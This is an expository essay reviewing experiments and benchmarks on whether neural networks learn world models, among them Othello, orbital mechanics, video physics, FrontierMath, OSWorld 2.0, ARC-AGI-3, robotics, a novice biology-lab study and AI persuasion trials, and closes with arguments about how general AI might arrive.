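On this line, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating equal positions alike and 0.68 for separating different ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no useful information. Every move it predicted was still legal. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same measures, so network design matters even for a task this small.

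For the planets, the researchers trained the network further on the true gravitational force, then used a program to search for a formula that matched the network's force predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong, and three of them left out distance. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from the predictions of a simple method given the true positions and masses.

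A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so no observer could calculate the force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues therefore gave the network two true force values from each system in the test, so missing information doesn't explain its failure. But the five formulas are weaker evidence that the network learned five separate laws, because a formula search applied to poor predictions will partly fit their errors, which differ from sample to sample.

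Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how the network received its data. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each its own symbol. Before training, the symbols for two neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those for opposite sides of the solar system. Even after training on 20 billion symbols, the network had recovered only a rough map of space, and it couldn't calculate the force without accurate distances.

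Liu and colleagues instead gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, so that it learned to recover from its own small errors. They then varied how many past positions it could use. Newton's law needs only two. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × present position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

If a planet moves from 10 to 12 along a line, it would reach 14 without gravity. If gravity contributes −0.5, it reaches 13.5.

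A network restricted to two positions did develop an internal signal for the force, which the researchers could read off with an R² of 0.999. In a network given 100 positions, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but they could read off the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit with an R² of 0.998. This network seems to have fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. It also predicted orbits more accurately than the two-position network, because using many positions averages out noise.

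An accurate network may thus have a consistent model that differs from the one researchers are testing for. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force model would cope better with situations unlike the training data. For example, if a passing star pulled a planet off course, an ellipse fitted to the planet's old positions would give the wrong prediction. Their remedy, shortening the history the network sees, is hard to apply to a universal model. They already knew that two positions were enough, but nobody knows how much history is enough for human relationships.

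### Videos of moving balls

Many companies hope that networks trained to generate video will also learn physics. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested this with simple simulated videos of balls that rolled, collided or fell. They trained networks on 30,000 to 3 million videos, showed them the first three frames of a new video and measured the speed of the balls in the frames the networks generated.

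Inside the training range, the results were nearly perfect. For a ball rolling at constant speed, a network with 310 million parameters had an error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 error that comes from measuring the speed in a correct video. When the ball's size or speed lay outside the range, the error rose to 0.427, about 36 times as large. Neither more videos nor larger networks fixed this.

The models did much better on new combinations of familiar objects. The researchers made videos with four objects chosen from eight, which gives 70 possible sets, and trained on 60 of them. On the other 10 sets, the share of generated videos that looked physically wrong fell from 67% to 10% with more training data. This result is more relevant to a broad system than the failure outside the range, since most new situations in daily life combine familiar objects at familiar speeds.

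Kang and colleagues also found that the networks often copied the nearest training example instead of applying a rule. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a network sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction for no reason. A network trained on red balls and blue squares turned a red square into a ball, because colour had more influence on its predictions than shape.

These networks were small and learned only from cartoon-like shapes. But the survey *World Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about current video generators. They usually show objects falling and liquids flowing plausibly, but nothing in them forces every video to obey the laws of physics. The survey considers it an open question whether a network can learn how an environment responds to actions by passively watching video.

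### Tests on large language models

The networks in these experiments learned one narrow subject from scratch, whereas large language models learn from text about streets, planets and people. Early tests found inconsistencies in these models too. In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues also gave GPT-4 puzzles about where three people sit. It solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression. When two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible.

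In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and the force at 10 of 450 moments. Most of their predictions for the other moments were poor. But the prompt labelled the force only as an "outcome", so the models had to infer what the numbers represented before they could apply a law that was certainly in their training data. The test covered five solar systems, and all three models are now more than a year old.

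The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar failures. GPT-4 and other models of its time invented routes and went round in circles when a test required shortcuts or detours. Language models also scored below people on EWoK, a test of basic physical and social knowledge. It uses pairs of nearly identical descriptions, only one of which makes sense. For instance, if Ali pushes a cup towards Ben, the cup ends up nearer to Ben, not further away. EWoK tests both kinds of knowledge in one system, but it doesn't show whether learning one helped with the other.

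Newer models navigate better when they reason before answering. In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026), models had to find their way using text maps that showed only part of their surroundings. Only models trained to reason step by step navigated well, and GPT-5 hit few or no obstacles. This is progress, but these models were given partial maps, while the network in the taxi test had to build its own map during training.

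One recent experiment seems to show a far larger gap between language models and world models. Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, wrote the rules of a new game, FLUX, in ordinary language and turned them into a simulator that tracks the exact state of play. Agents trained in the simulator won about 79% of their games, while language models given only text won about 11%. The language models made illegal moves, lost track of the game and planned only a short way ahead.

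The agents had the advantages of knowing the exact state and having practice at the game. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed, or how a language model would have done with a written record of the state. Alaswad and colleagues call it a proof-of-concept case study, which seems right. It supports the claim that tracking the state helps in a long game, but it can't show that training on text prevents a network from learning how a world works, particularly since the simulator came from a text.

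### One algorithm for many tasks

DreamerV3 is the best-known evidence that building a world model doesn't require expertise in each domain. It learns to predict the results of actions in an abstract state, then practises using those predictions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the same settings worked for every set of tasks, including tasks in two- and three-dimensional worlds, with camera images or joint positions as input, and with button presses or continuous movements as actions. According to *TransDreamerV3* (2025), DreamerV3 has succeeded on more than 150 tasks and was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human guidance, though only occasionally.

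DreamerV3 uses the same training method across many domains, which counts against the view that every field needs its own method. But it trains a new network for each task, so learning Minecraft does not improve its performance at an Atari game. A single broad system also needs one set of learned parameters that works in many domains, and preferably learning in one domain should help in another.

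Some evidence suggests that training in one domain can help in a related one. In 2023, the Open X-Embodiment collaboration pooled recordings from 22 different robots and found that training on the pool improved several robots' performance. In 2024, Aryabumi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere reported that adding code to a language model's training data raised its scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2%. Khetarpal and colleagues' robot arm also relied on a language model trained on general text to list its possible actions.

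It isn't surprising that robot arms can learn from other robot arms, or that code, which is full of explicit logical steps, helps with reasoning. Going from how objects fall to how jealous people behave is a much larger jump. Chu and colleagues write that differences between domains make direct transfer "non-trivial", and the successful transfers so far don't contradict that.

### Whether networks converge on the same model

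If networks trained on very different data ended up with the same internal model, that would suggest there is one model to find. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that photographs and sentences are both partial views of one underlying reality, and that networks trained on either converge on a shared statistical model of it as they improve.

A common way to measure the similarity is to compare neighbours. Suppose a network trained on photographs places "cat" closest to "dog" and "tiger", and a network trained on text places it closest to "dog" and "mouse". They share one of two neighbours, so "cat" scores 0.5. Averaging over many items gives a score for the two networks. But if there are only four other animals, two networks with random neighbours would also share one of two on average, so a score means little without a comparison to chance.

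Gröger and colleagues (2026) challenge the reported convergence in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) summarises their argument as saying that larger networks offer more room for accidental similarities, which may explain part of the apparent trend. Other researchers accept that something converges but disagree about what it is. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) favours the structure of relations between items over their exact geometry, and finds the same pattern in networks for video and text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

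Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the networks had found the truth. In the cup example, two networks with no information about the woman's intention would learn the same 40% chance, and both would leave out what decides whether the cup moves. *The Concept of Representation in ML* makes the related point that the evidence fits the much weaker claim that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

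Most of this research also compares how networks represent images and text, not actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the extension to actions as "largely unexplored". The research therefore gives some support to the convergence hypothesis for descriptions of objects and scenes, but so far it provides little evidence on whether all good networks will learn the same transition function.

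### Scale, training objective or test design

No single cause explains all these failures. Small scale is the most obvious possible cause, because the networks trained from scratch had at most 1.5 billion parameters. More data helped with new combinations of objects in video but did little for balls outside the training range, and ten times as many near-shortest routes did little for the taxi networks. Liu and colleagues found that cutting the number of intervals per coordinate from 7,000 to 128 greatly improved the map of space, while the benefit of adding data shrank. Networks thousands of times larger might still behave differently, but these results show that the coverage and form of the data can matter more than the amount.

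The training objective explains part of the pattern. A network trained to predict legal moves can do well while ignoring differences between board positions that rarely affect those moves. When Vafa and colleagues further trained an Othello network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that still had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Such a network resembles the value-equivalent models that Grimm and colleagues describe, which are accurate enough for a certain use but wrong elsewhere.

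Even so, learning to predict moves helped the Othello networks considerably with other tasks. A transformer first trained to predict moves correctly identified which player had more pieces 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch. Using the same objective, Liu and colleagues obtained either an ellipse model or a force model, depending on how many past positions the network could use. A network trained to predict the next step can therefore learn the underlying law, but isn't guaranteed to.

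Test design explains the most about the networks' failures in the taxi experiment, where a measure of consistency turned out to depend on ride length. It explains much less in the ball experiment, where the networks' errors are visible on screen. Across the experiments, the best predictor of failure is how far a test goes beyond the training data. One broad system with uneven accuracy can still be useful despite this limit, as long as its users know where the training data end. But a government that tries a new policy, as in Lucas's objection, is already outside those data.

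### One joint network or several separate ones

None of the experiments described here compares a joint physical and social model, of the kind Zhang and colleagues propose, with separate connected models that use the same amount of computation. A fair comparison would also give both sides the same data, because a joint network that won only by seeing more data would not show that joint training helps. For city traffic, one side would train a single network on vehicle movements and drivers' goals, and the other would divide the same computation among a vehicle model, a driver model and the connection between them. The test would need questions about vehicles, about drivers, and about how they interact, such as how traffic changes when drivers are late for work.

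The evidence gives reasons to expect either result. Gains from pooling robot data suggest that a joint network could use its resources more efficiently where domains share structure. But the taxi network's errors came from packing thousands of overlapping signals into a small space, so a network that also had to store drivers' moods might suffer more interference unless it were larger.

Separate parts can also work well together. In *One Agent to Guide Them All* (2026), one module built an accurate map of a building and a language model used the map to choose where to go. Adding the map improved navigation in every setting the researchers tried. Replacing the language model with a stronger one then raised the success rate from 37.2% to 47.2% without any change to the rest of the system, which is a practical advantage of separate parts. However, walls don't move, so the map module never needed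 predictions from the language model. A vehicle model would need predictions from a driver model at every step.

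## Which domains released AI systems handle well

Nobody has run a fair comparison between joint and separate networks, but companies have released language models that each write proofs, operate office software, play unfamiliar games and argue about politics. As the sceptical argument predicts, these models have improved at different speeds in different fields, but the order in which the fields improved is harder to explain.

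### Mathematics

FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a collection of original problems by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that returns the answer, so a computer can mark it.

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, had 50 problems when it appeared in July 2025, and the best model solved about 5% of them. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, which would be 3 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 98%.

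The first and last of these scores come from different sets of problems. A June 2026 update corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43, of which 41 are private, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The change in problems can't account for the rise, because even if o4-mini had deserved credit for all 12 corrected problems, it would have solved at most 15 of 41, or 37%.

OpenAI also funded the benchmark and had access to the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48 private problems. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems Epoch had held back and only 25% of those OpenAI could see, so access doesn't seem to have helped it. Astra's score of 97.6% on 41 problems means it got only one wrong, so it must have solved nearly all the held-back problems too.

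Plenty of mathematics is still beyond AI systems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) consists of 68 conjectures from problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all open in August 2026. By 29 October, people and AI systems had settled 17 of them. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematics is an unusually easy world to learn in because its rules never change, nothing relevant is hidden, and a proof checker can show within minutes whether a model has made a mistake.

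### Long tasks on a computer

Office work also happens inside a computer, but an agent can't directly see much of what matters. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, has 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expenses claim on an old web portal. It must find the amount in a pile of receipts, recover an employee's details from an earlier report, react to an email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

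The benchmark has two scores. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent earns a share of the task's points for the checkpoints it passes. The partial score is the agent's average share over all tasks, and the binary score is the percentage of tasks on which it earns all the points. An agent that earns 100%, 80% and 30% of the points on three tasks has a partial score of 70% and a binary score of 33%.

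In June 2026, the best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% and a binary score of 20.6% in the same run. The binary score is so strict that an agent with a 0.95 probability of passing each of 27 independent checkpoints would complete only a quarter of its tasks. But that agent would have a partial score of 95%, so occasional slips can't explain Opus's results, and Opus was missing large parts of many tasks.

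The agents could click buttons and write code well enough, but they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived mid-task, guessed instead of asking the user, and didn't check their work. They had the most trouble with tasks that depended on a hidden state. They also did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and no model in that comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes.

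On the original OSWorld benchmark, whose tasks take a person about two minutes, the leading agents score 79–83%. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that specialised phone agents can do nearly all of the simpler, single-app tasks in the AndroidWorld benchmark. But the same model can be reliable on two-minute software tasks and hopeless on three-hour ones, so "software" is too coarse a category for predicting what an AI system can do.

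The June results are already old. OpenAI says Astra, released in September, sets a new state of the art in computer use. Newer scores are comparable with the 20.6% only if both use binary scoring and cover the same tasks. *RSIAgent* (2026), for example, uses a later release of the benchmark and only the 82 tasks that run offline.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize, comes closest to testing whether a system can build a world model from scratch. It consists of abstract, turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover by experiment what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all the games. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best AI score, 0.50%, according to the revised launch paper. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7%.

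The same page also reports 99.9% for Astra, using a different harness, the program that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for all companies' models, lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness, used for the 99.9%, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The 62.7% came from the Standard harness, so it is the figure to compare with other models' scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the site's launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with an earlier model's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

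Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best result in the Standard harness. OpenAI reported the effect in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A poor record of past moves may also explain some failures like those in the FLUX experiment, where language models lost track of a game they knew only from text. An engineer can fix such a record without retraining the model.

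Astra also learned quickly. In the Provider Adapter harness, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from AI.

Astra's notes recorded objects, coordinates and rules in a compact algebraic shorthand. In a separate test that allowed it to run code, it wrote a navigation program for a maze, added rules for combat, then modelled the guards' patrols and compared its predictions with what happened. Chu and colleagues give their highest rank to models that revise themselves when their predictions fail. But Astra built a new small model for each game and didn't need one that covered all of them. The usual choice between a universal model and a set of permanent domain models leaves out this kind of breadth.

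The games have fixed rules, clear goals and no element of chance. ARC Prize itself states that they don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra has reached general intelligence. A program can learn what a lever does by pulling it twice, but a manager who insults an employee to see what happens can't undo the insult.

### The physical world

According to Fortune (2026), companies hope to use models of the physical world to predict what happens if a child runs in front of a self-driving car, teach a home robot to fold clothes, and rehearse surgical operations. Released systems are still far from being able to do these things.

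Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, turns a text prompt into a scene that a user can move through at 24 frames per second. DeepMind claimed that scenes stay consistent for a few minutes and that the model retains off-screen details for about one minute. DeepMind also named interactions between several independent agents as an unsolved problem. Google has since released a research preview, Project Genie.

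NVIDIA's Cosmos models continue a scene as video, starting from text, an image or a clip. NVIDIA advertised up to 30 seconds of video for the version it released in late 2025. Marble, from Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, builds a three-dimensional place from text, pictures, video or a rough layout. It fills in parts of the place that the input doesn't show, but the place stays still. Marble is hardly a world model by the definition used here, since it doesn't predict what happens next.

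The newsletter *Right Once Drift Wrong* claims that every world model released so far stops resembling the world almost as soon as it starts running. This is too strong for Marble, where nothing moves, and the newsletter is written partly for investors rather than researchers. But drift is to be expected when a model bases new predictions on its own earlier ones, and most household jobs need more than minutes of consistency.

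V-JEPA 2 is the best documented of the four. Assran and colleagues at Meta, including LeCun, published it in 2025. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, using LeCun's method of predicting abstract states. They then used about 62 hours of robot recordings, in clips of about four seconds, to train a version that takes a robot's actions into account. They tested this version on robot arms in two laboratories new to the model, giving it pictures of the intermediate steps as goals. The arms picked up and placed a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%.

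Meta's team also tried planning with Cosmos. The robot arm took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds using Meta's own model, and never completed the pick-and-place task. Other labs need to repeat the comparison, because Meta was testing its own model against a competitor's. The result fits LeCun's view that a robot gains little from predicting every pixel.

The best published success rate for robots in unfamiliar homes depends on how much the robot has to do. *Robot Utility Models* (Etukuru et al., 2024) reported a 90% success rate on average in new places with new objects. Each of its five tasks, such as opening a drawer or picking up a napkin, had its own trained model, and a separate AI system checked the result and told the robot to retry after a failure. At that rate, failures would soon add up over a day of housework. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence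 showed a single model, π0.5, tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes outside its training data, though it still made mistakes.

These robot results are one to two years old, a long time in this field, and newer robots may do better. But there is no sign of a rise like the one in mathematics. The roboticist Hebert, who has worked in the field for more than four decades, told Fortune (2026) that world models are most useful as a faster and cheaper way to develop robots that can cope with their surroundings. How well they serve that purpose depends on whether a skill practised in the model still works on a real table.

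### Novices in a laboratory

Laboratory work involves both physical tasks and specialist knowledge that language models already have in written form. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that knowledge helps beginners. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble the steps of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025.

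Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 others (6.6%). The difference is far too small to be meaningful. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore can't rule out a useful effect, and the researchers' later analysis suggests a modest one. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, more people completed the step in the group with language models, and 69% of that group grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others.

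The failure occurred partly because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners couldn't recognize these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because a video shows how to hold the equipment.

Hong and colleagues measured how much AI helps a beginner, not how well it predicts an experiment. The models they tested were also much weaker than those of late 2026, so the result is a poor guide to what the newest models would do. But it does show that a high score on written biology questions can overstate how much a model helps in the lab.

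### Persuading people

Persuasion is one of the few fields in which researchers have shown that AI beats human experts, even though it is among the least understood. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change the minds of 6,923 participants in text conversations. For the political topics, each participant rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a chat.

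AI moved opinions further than every group of humans, beating ordinary people by 8.2 points, winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by 7 pence.

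Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the lead to volume. AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared, and the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted the size of the effect (R² = 0.89) better than the number of accurate claims did.

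An AI system that sends everyone facts needs to know a lot about the topic, but it doesn't need to predict how a particular listener will react. This success also doesn't conflict with the theorems on capable agents. Those theorems imply a world model only for agents that are competent at long and varied goals, and these conversations had a single goal and a median of six turns.

The number of claims may not explain everything, however. The trained debaters had raised theirs by 1.6, or 54%, to only about five per conversation. They matched the slowed-down AI with fewer than half as many claims, so they were probably doing something else well, such as choosing the right argument for the person. AI may do some of this too, but none of the experiments asked it to predict whose mind would change, which would be a much better test of whether it has a model of people.

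Five to ten months later, AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The skill of persuading a stranger for fifteen minutes is also a small part of what a model of society would have to cover.

### Which conditions fit the order

Four conditions could explain why AI progressed faster in some domains than in others: the amount of training data, the cost of a trial, the speed of feedback, and whether a computer can check the result. The entries in the table are rough judgements, except for the figures from the studies above.

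| Domain | Data | Cost of a trial | Feedback | Automatic check | Observed record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Plentiful | Low (up to $300 for an open problem) | Minutes to days | Yes | About 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, on different sets |
| Long computer tasks | Few records of whole jobs | About $72 for the best agent | Hours | Mostly, once someone has written it | 20.6% fully completed in June 2026 |
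| Unfamiliar games | None for the new game | Low | Immediate | Yes | 0.50% to 62.7% in six months |
| Robots in homes | Much video, little of it with robot actions | High (a robot, a room and someone to reset it) | Seconds to minutes | Rarely | 90% on five simple tasks in 2024 |
| Laboratory work by novices | Many written methods, few records of handling | High | Days to weeks | Partly, with instruments | No clear benefit from mid-2025 models |
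| Persuasion | Plentiful written argument | About £3 for a participant's time | Minutes, or months for lasting effects | No, a person has to answer | AI ahead of human experts |

Of the possible explanations for this order, the availability of automatic checks fits best. Mathematics and games have such checks, and they improved most. With a reliable check, a company can let a model attempt millions of problems and reward the successes without paying anyone to mark them. Most long office tasks have no ready-made check. OSWorld 2.0 needed dozens of tests written for each task, and people and other agents then had to look for loopholes.

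The amount of data is a weaker explanation for which domains these systems handle well. The new ARC-AGI-3 games had no records to learn from, while V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of video and still dropped boxes. Robots lack data that pair actions with results. Nobody can rerun a storm, but instruments have recorded decades of them, and weather networks show that enough good records can make up for the lack of experiments.

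Six domains are too few to separate the effect of automatic checking from the effects of other conditions. Where a computer can mark an attempt, trials are usually inexpensive and feedback is quick. Measurement may also explain part of the pattern. Researchers can follow progress month by month where marking is automatic, so a field without an automatic check may look slow partly because nobody has tested it recently.

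Persuasion doesn't fit well with the idea that AI does best where results can be checked quickly. A person has to respond before anyone knows whether an argument worked, and lasting effects take months to measure. AI may do well at persuasion because the standard is easier. A proof has to be correct, but an AI persuader only has to do better than people, who type slowly, and false claims don't seem to make it much less persuasive. If accuracy had counted, AI might have ranked differently. AI's success at forecasting public events is similar, because matching the best human forecasters doesn't require a good model of society.

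### What the scores leave out

Most of these benchmarks measure whether a system reached a goal, which it can often do without accurate probabilities for the results of its actions. To test those probabilities, researchers would have to compare them with how often the predicted events happen. For example, they could ask an office agent how likely a colleague is to approve a request, or a robot how likely a glass is to slip. Even the ARC-AGI-3 games can't test this well, because their outcomes never depend on chance.

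The separate scores also don't measure how well a system handles domains that interact. Astra's results in mathematics and games don't show whether it could predict how tiredness affects the way a nurse handles a syringe. Zhang and colleagues' case for a joint model depends on such interactions, and none of the tests described here measures them.

Outside researchers can do little to check the accuracy of commercial world models, because the companies that build them publish little, as TechCrunch reported in September 2026. A video of a convincing street scene doesn't show how often the model gets a street wrong. To judge whether a robot could safely practise in one of these models, a buyer would need to know how far the model's predictions are from real recordings after ten seconds, a minute and ten minutes, and how the error changes when the robot does something unusual.

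## Arguments and forecasts about the order of arrival

AI systems have so far improved fastest where a computer can check their work. Researchers draw different conclusions from this about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means one system that can do most of what people can do. Some expect it within a few years, others around 2050 or never. They disagree about how progress in one field affects the others and about which abilities "general" includes.

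### Three accounts of the order

On the field-by-field account, AI masters one field after another, and general ability comes last, if at all. Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith take this view furthest, arguing in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) that general AI is impossible, whatever AI achieves at single tasks. The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a milder case in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* (Understanding AI), that for many real problems AI systems will have to collect data as slowly as people do. The field-by-field account assumes that learning one field helps little with the next, so an AI system's success in a field it wasn't trained in would count against the account. GPT-6 Astra's success in unfamiliar games is weak evidence of this kind, because a player can experiment without harming anyone. Similar success in an unfamiliar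 hospital would be much stronger evidence.

On the broad-first account, one system with some ability in nearly every field arrives early, and its abilities then improve at different rates. OpenAI's strategy of scaling up language models, which Brodsky describes in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, is a bet on something like this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, suggests that even "research taste", the judgement of which problems matter, may be another skill that AI systems lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. The account assumes that general training gives a system some initial ability in every field. It would be hard to defend if general models kept growing for years while the weak fields, such as housework by robots, improved only through purpose-built systems.

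OpenAI and Anthropic also take seriously a research-first account, in which AI automates AI research and the faster research then improves AI everywhere else. This requires that most AI research can be automated and that the resulting skills carry over to other fields. Anthropic expects them to carry over to the rest of science and thinks robotics "might quickly follow". The account would be wrong if agents did nearly all the work in AI laboratories for two years and new models improved no faster than before. It would also be wrong about the order if models improved much faster at software while robots improved at their old pace.

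A broad system could become an excellent AI researcher long before it became a passable nurse, so the broad-first and research-first accounts can both be true. Yann LeCun's view doesn't fully match any of the three accounts. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that language models do well at programming and mathematics but that the next breakthrough will come from systems that predict the physical world, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report relaying The Korea Herald. He pointed out that nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere, although a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026) reports that a month earlier, in Paris, he repeated his view that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. He therefore expects general ability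 to come after a change of method, but neither report gives a date for it.

LeCun often supports this by comparing children with chatbots. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he repeated the comparison in July 2026. In Brodsky's account, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in as much visual data as the largest language models get from text that would take a person half a million years to read. This is a good reason to doubt that text is enough, but it gives little reason to think video is enough. V-JEPA 2 was trained on over 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, yet the robot arms it controlled still often failed to pick up and place a box. A child also spends those hours grabbing and dropping things, which may matter more than how much she sees.

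### Whether general ability needs a universal model

Sceptics often argue that general AI will come late because a universal world model is very hard to build, or is an ill-posed goal. This assumes that a system can't be generally capable without such a model. People seem to be a counterexample. A woman who moves to a foreign city doesn't know how the bus tickets work or what annoys her new neighbours. She watches the other passengers, asks the neighbours, and tries both keys in the front door. She gets by with a poor model of the city because she can correct her mistakes.

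Correction can make up for a lot of inaccuracy in a model. Suppose a robot waiter's estimate of its own position is off by 1 cm, and the error doubles every second that it moves without looking. After ten seconds the estimate is off by about 10 metres. If the robot uses the same model of its own movement but looks once a second and corrects its estimate to within 1 cm, the error never exceeds 2 cm.

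A single model that described everything in the same detail might even make planning harder. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Brodsky that researchers have known since the 1960s that simple, uniform world models make planning intractable. Nobody could plan a holiday by working out the 800 million muscle movements it will take. People instead use many models at different levels of abstraction, from booking a flight to moving a finger. One broad system could contain all these levels, so Russell's point counts against a uniform model but not against a broad one.

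The human comparison is limited because some definitions of AGI demand more than any one person can do, such as outperforming top professionals in every office job. Humanity meets that standard by dividing the work among specialists, each using a partial model. This suggests that a set of partial models could meet it too, if something coordinated them as effectively as contracts, managers and conversation coordinate people.

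People also share assumptions about what others are likely to want. An AI system would have to learn these from human writing or get them from its designers.

Looking and asking also don't help when the answer comes too late. Worden's guard has to predict harm before it releases a chatbot's reply, and a government can't test a war before starting it. People handle such decisions badly too, so an AI system could share this weakness and still be as general as a person. But the sceptics' step is much stronger if "general AI" means a system that others can safely trust with irreversible decisions. For everything else, the difficulty of a universal model implies slow progress in certain fields, because an agent that can't learn a field's dynamics in advance can learn them only as fast as it gains experience, as Richens and colleagues noted.

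### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Landgrebe and Smith defend the missing premise directly. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a critical reply to their book, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. Engineers can build human-level intelligence only by emulating the brain's cognitive system in software.
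3. To emulate it, they need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. No mathematics can predict a complex system well enough.
5. So human-level AI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" to mean, among other things, that averages lose essential information about a system and that its behaviour depends on more than the last step or two. Coin tosses are simple because tossing one coin a thousand times gives about the same share of heads as tossing a thousand coins once, and no toss depends on earlier ones. Marriages are complex because statistics on a thousand couples are little help in predicting what one couple will do next, and an old quarrel can still matter. A model can allow for the quarrel, though, if its state includes it.

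Premise 2 is the weakest. Rapaport distinguishes *emulating* a system, which means copying how it works in detail, from *simulating* it, which means getting the same results by any method. A pocket calculator gets the same answers as a schoolchild without copying the child's brain. He says that most AI researchers want the results, and that any system within the range of human ability would do.

The argument can work without premise 2, because Landgrebe and Smith add that the world in which an AI agent acts is full of complex systems. They say that inexact predictions are not enough for a machine to replace people in complex tasks, and that any approximate model of a complex system will deviate exponentially from reality. This is the best defence of the step from "no universal model" to "no general AI", since it would apply to any agent, whatever its design.

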